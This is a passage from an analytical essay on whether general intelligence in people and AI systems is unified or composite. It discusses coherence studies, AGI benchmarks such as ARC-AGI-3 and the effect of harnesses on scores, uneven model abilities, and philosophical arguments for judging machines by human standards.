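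The simulations show that separate motives can be useful, but not that human motives are organised this way. In the 2022 version, the resources never ran out, satisfying one need never directly affected another, and the researchers chose the needs in advance. All four learners also used the same learning procedure and received the same information. They were specialised by goal, not by learning method, so a supporter of the general-purpose view could accept the result.

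### Intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, suspected that more intelligent systems are generally less unified. He recruited 14 people who had PhDs or were studying for them, most with experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 well-known people, other organisms, organisations and AI models. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, meaning capability, and six others ranked it by coherence. He explained coherence in several ways, asking how well a single fixed goal could explain something's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided being a "hot mess" that undermined itself.

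In a survey that Sohl-Dickstein called a pilot study, the entities in each category that one group considered more intelligent were often the ones another group considered less coherent. The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because questions about coherence can have different answers for the same entity. For example, a parent who balances work, children and friendships may have consistent goals but not a single one. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but look less so because we understand fewer of their actions.

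A system can become less coherent and still become more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 100 to 200 while that fraction falls from 60% to 40%, effectiveness rises from 60 to 80.

He later helped to measure coherence in AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same problems at least 30 times each and divided their errors into two parts:

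error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose results vary but average out to the right one.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions and programming. Incoherence was higher on problems where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also higher in the longer attempts at the same problem, although these were about as successful as the shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. They tended to be more incoherent on the hardest questions, but that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers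 to the same question reduced incoherence, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

These models all date from 2025. The measure can also rate a model that succeeds more often as more incoherent. For a single software test that a model's code passes in a fraction p of attempts, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is p. A model that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9, while one that always fails scores 0. The critical post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a rock would count as extremely coherent by this definition, and that a model with tiny errors could be highly "incoherent" and still pursue unwanted goals effectively.

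Anthropic presents the study as a test of the idea behind the survey, but the two define coherence differently. The survey asked whether one set of goals could explain something's behaviour as a whole. The study measured whether a model made the same mistake each time it tried the same problem. A burglar who chooses a different house every night is hard to predict but has a stable goal. The results are good evidence that long tasks made these models less predictable when they failed, and weaker evidence about whether they had conflicting goals.

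### Whether an AI agent needs to be unified

If an AI agent had to have one fixed set of goals that explained everything it did, people would not meet that requirement. Enactivists' individuality condition concerns whether a system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, so it doesn't require a fixed set of goals. A fairer requirement would exclude only systems whose disunity stops them from achieving their goals.

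Ainslie's impatient person is an example of one such kind. Suppose she has been promised the £30. Ten days beforehand, she would pay up to £4.41 to swap it for the £100 due three days after it, because that is how much more the £100 is worth to her then. On the day the £30 is due, she would pay up to £5 to swap back. After both trades, she would have the £30 she started with but could be about £9 poorer.

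But a system can avoid this trap without having a single goal. *Selection processes for subagents* gives the example of a competitive market, in which people trade only if nobody ends up worse off. No series of trades can leave the market with a sure loss, yet in general no single ranking of outcomes explains its behaviour. In the same way, someone torn between her career and her family might change her plans only when the change harms neither. She would sometimes be stuck with her current plans, but no series of changes could leave her career or her family worse off.

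A defender of stricter standards can reply that people can also reflect on their internal conflicts and settle them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. The addict takes a side in his own conflict, which neither a market nor Dulberg and colleagues' four learners can do. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledges that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent.

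Gazzaniga's patient sincerely gave a unified account of actions that had separate causes, so people's own accounts are not enough to show that reflection settles a conflict. We have to look at what they do next. If a smoker decides to quit, throws away her cigarettes and refuses one a month later, her actions are evidence that she settled the conflict. We could judge an AI agent similarly, by giving it two aims that come into conflict halfway through a long job. It would need to notice the conflict, decide between the aims or ask the person who set them, and then keep to the decision when the same conflict came up again.

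## Tests of AI systems against the human standard

Most tests of AI generality measure either how many things a system can already do or how efficiently it learns something new. They give the system one goal at a time, so they reveal little about how it would handle conflicting goals.

### Ten abilities from human testing

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two OpenAI models, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory divides each broad human ability, such as memory, into narrow ones, such as remembering the gist of a story. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth up to 10 points, and a system that scored all 100 would count as AGI.

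| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
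| Storing long-term memories | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that breadth in this definition means covering many domains and does not require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. In principle, a developer could earn most of the points by combining ten unrelated programs. The test therefore suits the composite view, which describes people in much the same way.

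Equal weights also let strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that remembers nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, however fast it is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. The choice of formula matters a great deal for an uneven system such as GPT-5, whose total would be zero if the ten scores were multiplied instead of added. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

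They left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or moving parts. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), this removed six of the sixteen broad abilities in one version of the theory, which include smell, touch and the control of movement. Researchers who think the body is part of the mind would not draw the line there. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a rival score that gives sensing and movement half the weight:

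generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

Each ability scores 0, 0.5 or 1. A system with perfect cognitive scores that could not sense or move would get 0.5, while Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct nothing for its inability to move. But the rival formula would also lower the score of a person with severe paralysis, such as Stephen Hawking. Neither set of weights follows from evidence about how human abilities work together.

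Tests designed for people can also mislead when AI systems take them. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning tasks is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on their choices. GPT-5 got no points for this kind of adaptation. But some of the Tsimane and Kunene children also had trouble with a simpler card-sorting test, and children in rural Kunene look after livestock competently. High scores can mislead too. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that human exams assume the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably do much of a lawyer's other work, but we can't assume the same of a language model that passes.

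### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and the definition depends on four further terms:

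- The scope is the range of tasks on which we judge the system.
- Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, such as built-in knowledge.
- Experience is what it encounters while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the new situations differ from those it has already met.

Suppose two students reach the same standard in Spanish after 50 lessons, but one already spoke Portuguese. The other learned more efficiently, because she started with less relevant knowledge. But if the final exam only repeated sentences from the lessons, it would show little about either student's intelligence, because the generalisation difficulty would be low.

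*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises the measure as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the learning required. It adds that this makes generality a matter of degree.

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet defines intelligence relative to a scope of tasks and uses the human scope as his standard for general AI. Under this definition, people can be general across the tasks that humans learn and hopeless outside them, which is close to LeCun's position.

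The definition rewards the kind of learning that the general-purpose view emphasises, and treats specialised programs mostly as a head start. If a child learns to recognise faces quickly because evolution prepared her to, that preparation counts among her priors. But what she inherited is hard to compare with what a language model gained from reading billions of words, because we have no common unit for them. Chollet proposes testing people and machines on tasks that require only a similar set of basic knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, also questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Most of us would consider someone intelligent if they learned slowly but eventually understood a subject better than anyone else.

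### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, turned these ideas into a series of tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the latest version, a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. Players must explore to find out what their actions do, predict what will happen next, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. In one game, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

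Before the release, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test compares the number of actions an AI system takes on each level with the median among the people who completed that level. Counting actions limits how much experience a system can use within a game.

The participants collectively solved all the games, but each attempted only about nine in a session. The baseline also leaves out anyone who failed to complete a level. It is therefore a somewhat higher standard than a typical person's performance.

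When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. At maximum reasoning effort with the second harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many per level as the baseline. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games the systems eventually solved.

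By the test's measure, Astra learned these games more efficiently than people did, but the measure counts only experience gained during a game, not the model's training. The games require little specialist knowledge, so having read a great deal helps less. Practice on similar games is still an advantage, and developers could train a model on many of them. A person who had spent years playing puzzle games that come without instructions would also need fewer actions.

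ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they omit much of what makes ordinary life difficult, such as other people changing their minds. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and suggested that people might later say AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model.

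### Which score describes the agent?

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

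ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the top row. With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than its best score in the Standard harness, so keeping its earlier work helped it more than reasoning for longer. The Next Web also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness.

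OpenAI had already made a similar argument about Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it was surprised that a model that had solved longstanding problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. The Decoder explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

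Later models show similar gaps. In *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on results the foundation released in December, Faisal (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 100% with the Provider Adapter harness and 70.3% with the Standard harness. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon are 97.5% and 49.8%. The harness can also change how the models rank. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness at 81.2%, but it is behind GPT-6.2 in an ARC Prize table that lists it at 97.72% and doesn't state which harness each model used.

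A comparison between AI systems and people depends as much on the conditions of the human test as on those of the AI test. ARC Prize's participants had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. People would be in a position more like that of a model in the Standard harness if a different person made each move and left notes for the next. They would probably need more moves than someone playing alone, and might fail at games that most people find easy. But pencil and paper would probably help people in games with many objects to track.

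The Provider Adapter score is therefore fairer to compare with the human baseline, because a person doesn't lose most of her reasoning after every move. It is also closer to what a user would get from the complete system. The Standard score better measures how well the model itself chooses what to remember, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

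Other harnesses give a system far more than continuity of thought. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. For the maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, since human participants had no such tools. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, although the company was testing its own product.

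Astra's programs also illustrate how the general-purpose and composite views can both be partly right. Each program worked on one kind of problem in one game, but the model that wrote them could write such programs for other games too. If we watched only the final moves, we might conclude that the agent consisted of specialised programs and miss the more general ability that produced them.

Hendrycks and colleagues would be less impressed by some of this support. They use the term "capability contortions" for using one strength to hide a weakness, such as giving a model a very long text to reread because it cannot store lasting memories. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and stops working over days or weeks. A system might finish every game in ARC-AGI-3 this way and be unable to recall the next day what it had learned. But if its harness saved useful notes and retrieved them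 reliably, the system as a whole would remember, much as Otto does with his notebook.

### Uneven abilities

AI researchers often call current systems "jagged" because they perform very well on some problems and surprisingly badly on others. A model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of visual puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the first test and 5.81% on the second. A model that can solve puzzles set out on a page can evidently still struggle to explore an unfamiliar game. But as Sol's case suggests, some of the difference may come from the harness and not from the model's ability to learn.

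The strongest models are uneven in less obvious ways. Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Anthropic says the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics and could control robots in tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Anthropic also reports that the model outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots in a test with a simulated two-armed robot. If that result holds up elsewhere, it counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' expectation that specialists will beat a more general system, and against the idea that language models are useless for physical tasks.

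Part of the jaggedness in AI systems' scores comes from the choice of standard. Hendrycks and colleagues define a proficient adult's score as 100, so human abilities look perfectly even. If 100 were instead a language model's level in each of ten subjects, including translation between fifty languages and recall of medical facts, most people would look extremely jagged. Magnus Carlsen would look jagged on almost any scale that included chess, because he is so much better at it than at other things.

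A model might solve one problem and then fail at a nearly identical one. The Yale Review gives an example from research at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday, so he has 190 in total. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small, which doesn't change the total. Someone who subtracted those five would answer 185. In 2025, every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this one.

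Changes of this kind affect people too. In Cosmides's experiments, a story about rationed cassava greatly changed how people treated a rule with the same logical form. The Yale Review argues that the unevenness of AI systems is still different in kind, because one human skill often predicts similar skills. Factor analyses have found that scores on varied tests do rise and fall together across models, but that doesn't guarantee that any one model will handle two versions of a problem equally well. To measure this kind of unevenness, testers would have to reword each problem several times and report how often each person or AI system solved every version.

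### How a system gets its answers

A system can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. The Yale Review describes a neural network that could tell very accurately from photographs whether a skin lesion was malignant. Researchers found in 2018 that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers had appeared more often in its training pictures of malignant lesions. Measuring its accuracy on similar photographs could not reveal this, but a clinic that never used rulers, or always did, would soon have noticed.

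Remembered answers can also make an AI system look better at solving new problems than it is. GPT-4, for example, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

Even a system that finds legitimate answers can do so in more than one way. A language model adding 47 and 38, for example, might combine several heuristics, rules of thumb that each cover a limited set of cases. One might place the answer in the eighties, and another might give a last digit of 5 whenever the two numbers end in 7 and 8. Together they give 85. Or the model might use one addition procedure for prices, distances and dates alike. Either kind of model could get full marks on an arithmetic test, just as a child who has memorised the times tables may do as well as one who understands multiplication.

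Researchers can try to tell whether a network relies on narrow heuristics or shared mechanisms by disabling parts of it, much as neurologists study patients with brain damage. If disabling one part affects only sums that end in 5, that part probably implements a narrow heuristic. If it makes the network worse at every kind of addition, or at both addition and logic, the part is more likely to belong to a shared mechanism. A network could well contain both narrow heuristics and shared mechanisms, as the brain seems to.

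Astra's notes show its methods less directly. One note recorded the turn and the player's coordinates, direction and inventory. ARC Prize interpreted such notes as compact models of the games, and they are better evidence of how Astra worked than its score is. But a system's written account may leave out what caused its actions, as the chicken shed explanation given by Gazzaniga's patient did. The testers also could not see part of Astra's reasoning in the harness that produced the 99.9% score.

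Many narrow heuristics can together cover a wide range of cases. With enough of them, a model might add almost any numbers that people use, and someone who only wanted help with household accounts would have no reason to care how. The method would matter for sums unlike those in the model's training, such as sums of numbers with hundreds of digits. A model with a real procedure for addition could still add these, while one that relied on heuristics might have none that applied.

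## What the composite view implies for judging AI agents

If people rely on many narrow routines and we still call them general, it seems unfair to deny that label to an AI system that works the same way. But researchers who agree that human competence is uneven draw very different conclusions about machines. Some would call uneven machines general too, some would drop the word or stop ranking minds on one scale, and others think we have to look first at how a system reaches its answers.

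### Equal standards for people and machines

Kilov argues for treating people and machines alike:

1. Human expertise consists mostly of specialised routines, which often fail when the task changes slightly.
2. We count people with this kind of expertise as intelligent.
3. We should judge machines by the standard we apply to people.

He concludes that a system of millions of weakly linked specialised modules, which he calls an "archipelago of experts", could be generally intelligent. One module might diagnose retinal diseases, another might organise deliveries, and another might read legal documents.

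The studies of chess players, surgeons and accountants support Kilov's first premise. He adds the case of Garry Kasparov, who in 1998 played a match in which both players could use a computer. Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, and said the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Kilov infers that Kasparov dominated mainly by recognising patterns and calculating quickly, which a computer can also do. He also concludes that it would be absurd to deny that Kasparov's play was intelligent.

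The argument is weaker where it moves from "intelligent" to "generally intelligent". We call Kasparov generally intelligent because he can also hold a conversation, cook a meal and learn a new job, not because he plays chess well. The evidence about experts shows that a general mind can contain many brittle skills, but it doesn't show that having enough of them is what makes it general.

In extracts from their *Nature* commentary on Daily Nous, Chen and his co-authors argue that we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and the problems they solve, without examining how their minds are organised. They argue that language models now provide more evidence of this kind than we usually ask of a person, so we should credit the models with it too.

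This argument assumes that people are general. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that some researchers deny this, but set that view aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran identified this assumption as the important step. If people are not general, then judging machines by the same standards only shows that machines with similar abilities are not general either.

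Judging people and AI by equal standards also requires being realistic about people. Chen and his co-authors argue that a language model's false statements don't disqualify it, because people also have false memories and state them confidently. One commenter replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. The objection is fair, and testers could check it by asking people and models how confident they are in each answer and comparing that confidence with their accuracy.

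We can treat people and machines equally and still draw different conclusions from the same test score. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions, so success on them does not entail general intelligence. For example, we can infer more about a person than about a language model from the same bar exam score. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, adds that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A system might have some degree of general intelligence and still fall short of the human range that most definitions of AGI require.

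### Measuring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no finite system, including a person, could be truly general, so they would give up generality as a goal. They also argue that a checklist of skills would never be complete, but that we can measure how quickly a system learns.

They therefore propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal. A system would have it if it could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The measure would be how quickly it learns new skills.

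Measuring how quickly an agent learns has a clear advantage over counting its skills. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen chosen at random. A robot that had practised in thousands of kitchens might pass without being able to learn much. We would learn more about what it could do in the future by timing how long it took to become competent at an unfamiliar job, such as repotting plants.

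A measure of speed still needs a list of tasks. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in a day and plumbing in a month, and another does the reverse. We can't say which adapts faster overall until we decide how much each job matters. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the list to tasks with "utility". They leave that term undefined and say the choice of definition is largely separate from their argument, but that choice would have a large effect on any score.

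It is also unclear what to count when measuring how efficiently an agent learns. A model might need ten thousand examples and get through them in a minute, while a person needs three examples and an hour. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which works for turn-based games but not for learning to write a legal brief.

Chen and his co-authors think the speed of learning has little to do with intelligence. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good at chess as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but an employer who wanted someone to learn an unfamiliar job would have some reason to prefer the faster learner. The evidence on transfer suggests this is not a very strong reason, since a person may learn chess quickly and other things slowly.

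### Generality without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that human abilities are limited, since almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. But they keep the term "general intelligence". They call a system more general the more kinds of goal it can achieve by using information, and the more kinds of environment it can do so in. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and there is no neutral way to sort them into types and decide how much each type counts. They conclude that generality varies by degree along a great many dimensions, and that any single score for it is arbitrary.

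Suppose one agent scores 90 for office work and 40 for household repairs, while another scores 50 and 70. The first agent wins by 65 to 60 if the two kinds of work count equally, but the second wins by about 63 to 57 if repairs count twice as much. The ranking depends on the weights, and neither set of weights is obviously wrong.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If one agent does at least as well as another at everything and better at some things, it ranks higher under any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. A single score also loses less information when abilities rise and fall together, as benchmark results do across language models. But those correlations come from models tested on existing benchmarks, and don't show how to compare a model with a person.

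Easwaran similarly thinks that people are clearly more general than thermostats, but that some animals, corporations and AI systems are too different from people to rank above or below them. In reply, the philosopher Cameron Buckner agreed that we will probably share the world with agents that are more general than us in some ways and much less general in others.

If we judged every creature only in its own surroundings, every species that survives would count as intelligent, and the word might no longer distinguish anything. Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction they have walked. This works very well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition avoids making the word so broad because it still requires breadth of ability, and the ant's method serves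 only a few goals in a few environments.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither one bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence. An image classifier may label a strawberry as a toy poodle, which no person would do, and critics often take such errors as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They also cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that image classifiers fooled by altered pictures were responding consistently to features that people can't see.

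It is reasonable to excuse a single failure, or a few similar ones, as the mark of an unfamiliar kind of mind. But if we excused every failure this way, no evidence could count against a system's generality. Failures at many different goals do count by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition, because they reduce the range of goals the system can achieve.

### Doing more with less

Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to solve a wide range of problems with a few compact ideas, adapted from one subject to another. This definition excludes many composites. A calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't compare them or turn one into something new. A gifted mathematician, they write, is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". They conclude that a system can keep gaining abilities without becoming intelligent.

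Krakauer and colleagues' main example is the inverse square law. At twice the distance from a lamp, its light is a quarter as strong, and at three times the distance, a ninth as strong. The same rule describes gravity, the force between electric charges, and sound spreading out in open air. Someone who understands it can use one idea for all these cases, while a collection of calculators would need a separate program for each. The researchers call this doing "more with less", as opposed to "more with more".

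They don't think performance alone can show whether a system has found a compact method or acquired many partial ones. In one set of results they discuss, a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) solved 1% of three-digit addition problems, one with 13 billion solved 8%, and one with 175 billion solved 80%. The largest model might have done either. Looking inside a network doesn't always answer the question either. Researchers found that a network trained on legal moves in the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board, but a later analysis described what it had learned as a large "bag of heuristics".

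Kilov replies that this standard would exclude most human thinking. People rarely apply a principle from one subject to another, and may not apply it even within the subject where they learned it. In a study by Voss and colleagues (1986), college graduates who had studied economics answered everyday economics questions no better than graduates who hadn't.

He also doubts that great discoveries come from a special ability to find unifying ideas. He favours the theory that scientists produce many ideas with little foresight of which will succeed, and keep the few that do. As evidence, he cites a finding that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to appear at any point in the sequence of their publications. If enough scientists look for unifying principles, some will succeed more than once partly by luck.

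But an idea found by luck is no less useful. The inverse square law saves work for everyone who learns it, however physicists arrived at it. The theory also requires scientists to recognise which of their ideas are worth keeping, and a collection of isolated specialists may not be able to do that.

The archipelago Kilov describes would draw no powerful analogies between domains, though he accepts that people sometimes do. People therefore have an ability that the archipelago lacks, even if they seldom use it, and an equal standard for people and AI agents has to take this into account. Most people will never discover a unifying law, but many can learn one at school and apply it with some help.

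Kilov is right, however, that there must be more to intelligence than compact ideas. An experienced nurse may recognise hundreds of warning signs that don't follow from any simple theory, and we wouldn't call her unintelligent for doing "more with more". Finding and using compact ideas is better understood as one important way to extend competence to new cases.

### How a system produces its answers

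Maudlin's look-up table gives good answers without being intelligent, so he thinks it matters how a system produces its answers. This conflicts with Chen and his co-authors' argument that we should judge machines by behaviour because we judge people that way. Maudlin replies that in a grocery store, a quick look is usually enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but it is no longer enough if we learn that people have been making convincing imitations. Asking for more evidence then is not bias, because in both cases we are using all the evidence we have. He thinks we know enough about how people and computers produce their answers to draw different conclusions from the same words.

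The comparison justifies looking more closely at machines, but it doesn't establish what to look for. An imitation apple fails to be a real one because of where it came from. The two sides disagree about whether a machine likewise fails to be intelligent because its answers have a different origin from ours. Maudlin requires a process "appropriately similar" to the human one, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect intelligent machines to work in very unfamiliar ways.

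A more useful question may be whether the process would work in cases the system has never encountered. A table with a reply to every conversation of up to 1,000 characters has no reply to one of 1,001. A process quite unlike human thought could still handle the longer conversation. This test gives a practical reason to judge a system by more than its past answers, though it doesn't settle whether the system understands anything.

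Researchers can sometimes learn how an agent works by changing it. Buckner mentions an experiment with AlphaGo, a program that normally plays the board game Go by combining pattern recognition with a search through possible moves. When its developers turned off the search, it still played at the level of a skilled human, so it didn't need to look ahead to play well. A record of its ordinary games would not have shown how much each part contributed.

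### Why a composite need not be general

Even if the human mind is entirely composite, a composite of specialised programs is not necessarily general. To be general, it must also select the right programs for a problem, combine what they produce, and cope when no existing program fits.

Suppose a company asks an AI system whether it can afford to move its annual conference to Lisbon. The system has excellent programs for reading contracts, comparing prices and preparing budgets. It still has to identify the current venue's contract as relevant, although the request doesn't mention it. If the contract program finds a cancellation fee, the system has to pass that figure to the budget program. And if Lisbon has just introduced an unusual tax on conferences, the system has to work out what to do without a program for it.

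Designers can't prepare for each combination of specialised programs, because 1,000 programs can form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. A composite agent needs some way to find useful combinations as problems arise.

Researchers who favour composite AI systems generally recognise this. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork AGI" formed by many agents with complementary skills, but notes that the agents would remain isolated without a way to communicate. Chang (2025), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that language models already contain the patterns they need and mainly lack a layer that selects patterns to fit the problem, checks the results and tracks progress. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for systems of several agents instead of one ever larger model. The simplest version sends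 each task to a suitable specialist, and more complex ones pass results from one agent to another. Goldfeder and colleagues also want specialists to work together where necessary, with coordination that is "engineered rather than assumed".

Good coordination can bring large gains. In an economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), coders and writers who work together each earn nearly three times what coders earned alone, although nobody has become better at coding. But the paper reports that OpenAI researchers find it difficult to get thousands of agents to divide up work on mathematical problems. The agents easily settle into working independently during training.

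Coping with new cases is harder still. A system that only assigns tasks to known specialists cannot handle a task that none of them can do. People can ask for instructions, try something and watch what happens, or adapt an idea from another subject. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it wrote new programs for an unfamiliar game. Kilov's archipelago would need at least one of these abilities to match a person's generality.

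If a single component selected and combined skills for every subject, it would itself be a general-purpose mechanism, and the system would be a mixture of the two kinds of mind. But coordination doesn't have to come from one component. In Barrett's enzyme model, many specialised parts select their own inputs from a common pool. We should therefore test whether the whole system selects, combines and extends its skills, without requiring a single component to coordinate them.

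We also have to decide which system we are testing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that coordinated AI agents could form a group agent, such as a fully automated company, with goals and beliefs distinct from those of its members. Such a company might be general even if every agent in it were narrow, as a hospital can treat more diseases than any one of its doctors can.

### An office agent that spoils a surprise

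Suppose a company tests an AI agent on 200 office tasks. It checks contracts, drafts a budget and reschedules a conference without a mistake. Then a manager asks it to invite the whole team to a surprise party for their colleague Priya, and it sends Priya an invitation too. This is its only failure, so it scores 99.5%.

Under equal standards, the company should find out how often good human assistants make mistakes like this. People also send emails to the wrong colleague, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. But Maudlin's point about evidence applies here. We know enough about people to know roughly what to expect from an assistant who makes such a slip, but less about what else might go wrong with the agent, so the company has good reason to investigate further.

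Chilson and Schwitzgebel would treat the failure as a possible blind spot. To find out how large it is, the company could give the agent 20 more tasks that require keeping information from someone, such as circulating interviewers' notes without sending them to the job candidate, or sharing a bid with partners but not with a rival firm. If the agent handles all 20 correctly, the party invitation was probably an isolated error. If it fails 15, it has a serious gap that the 99.5% score didn't reveal, because very few of the original tasks involved a secret.

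The party, the interview notes and the bid all involve a message that some people must not see. Krakauer and colleagues' account suggests correcting the agent about the party and then checking the other cases. An agent that has grasped the general idea should now protect the bid as well, while one that has only learned a rule about parties will need a new correction each time. Goldfeder and colleagues' measure would count the corrections needed before the errors stop. The agent would need a harness that preserves the corrections, or it could repeat the mistake the next day.

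The company should also ask the agent directly whether Priya ought to know about the party. If it says no, it had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it, just as people who had read the story of the general and the fortress often failed to apply it to the tumour until someone gave them a hint. It would then make more sense to have the agent check whether each recipient should see a message before sending it. A new module about parties wouldn't fix this failure.

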